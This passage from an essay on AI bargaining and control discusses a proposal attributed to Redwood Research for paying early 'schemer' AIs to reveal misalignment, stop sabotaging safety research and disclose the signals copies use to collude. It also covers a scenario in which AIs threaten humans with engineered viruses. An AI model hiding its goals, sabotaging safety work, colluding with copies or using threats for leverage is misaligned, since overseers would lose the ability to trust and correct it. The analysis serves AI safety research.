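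The scenario's explanation is that humans and Elara-3 dislike risk and bloodshed much more than the other AIs do. Suppose humans value space by the square root of their share. All of it is then worth 1, a quarter is worth 0.5, and a 90% chance of keeping everything is worth 0.9. They should accept a quarter only if they count the expected destruction from fighting as a loss of at least 0.4. A loss that large is conceivable, since the weapons include engineered viruses, but the example shows how much a party can lose in bargaining because it cares about the victims.

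Humans may do better by making deals earlier, before any AI is strong enough to threaten them. The closest practical work is Redwood Research's 2025 proposal, *Making deals with early schemers*. It concerns an AI that secretly has the wrong goals but has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developer to replace it with a more capable one, whose goals may be quite different. Humans could offer it something in return for revealing its misalignment, no longer sabotaging safety research, reporting security flaws, and disclosing the signals it would use to collude with other copies.

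In this proposal, humans are in the position of C from the previous section, which tried to pay B not to merge with A. The early AI can side with humans or with a later AI, but humans have a large advantage because the later AI doesn't exist yet and can't negotiate. C also risked B taking the money and merging anyway, and humans face a similar risk. Redwood Research suggests keeping most of the payment in escrow until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

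How much humans would have to offer depends on what the AI wants. If it values resources linearly and has a 1% chance of controlling everything, it should accept a guaranteed share of just over 1%, which is still an enormous amount. If its utility is the square root of its resources, just over 0.01% is enough. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will deliver, it would want more than 2% in the linear case and more than 0.04% in the square-root case.

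This makes credibility valuable, and humans don't have much of it. AIs aren't legal persons and can't sue anyone who breaks a promise to them. Redwood Research therefore proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests and control its payment, so that the AI wouldn't have to rely on the company that built it. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for the humans. The AI may reveal that it is misaligned and then forget the conversation, while the company keeps a record. Developers routinely tell AIs false things in tests and training, so an AI that receives a genuine offer may reasonably suspect another test. Redwood Research suggests that developers could add a mark that only they can produce to some messages, and promise never to lie in those messages.
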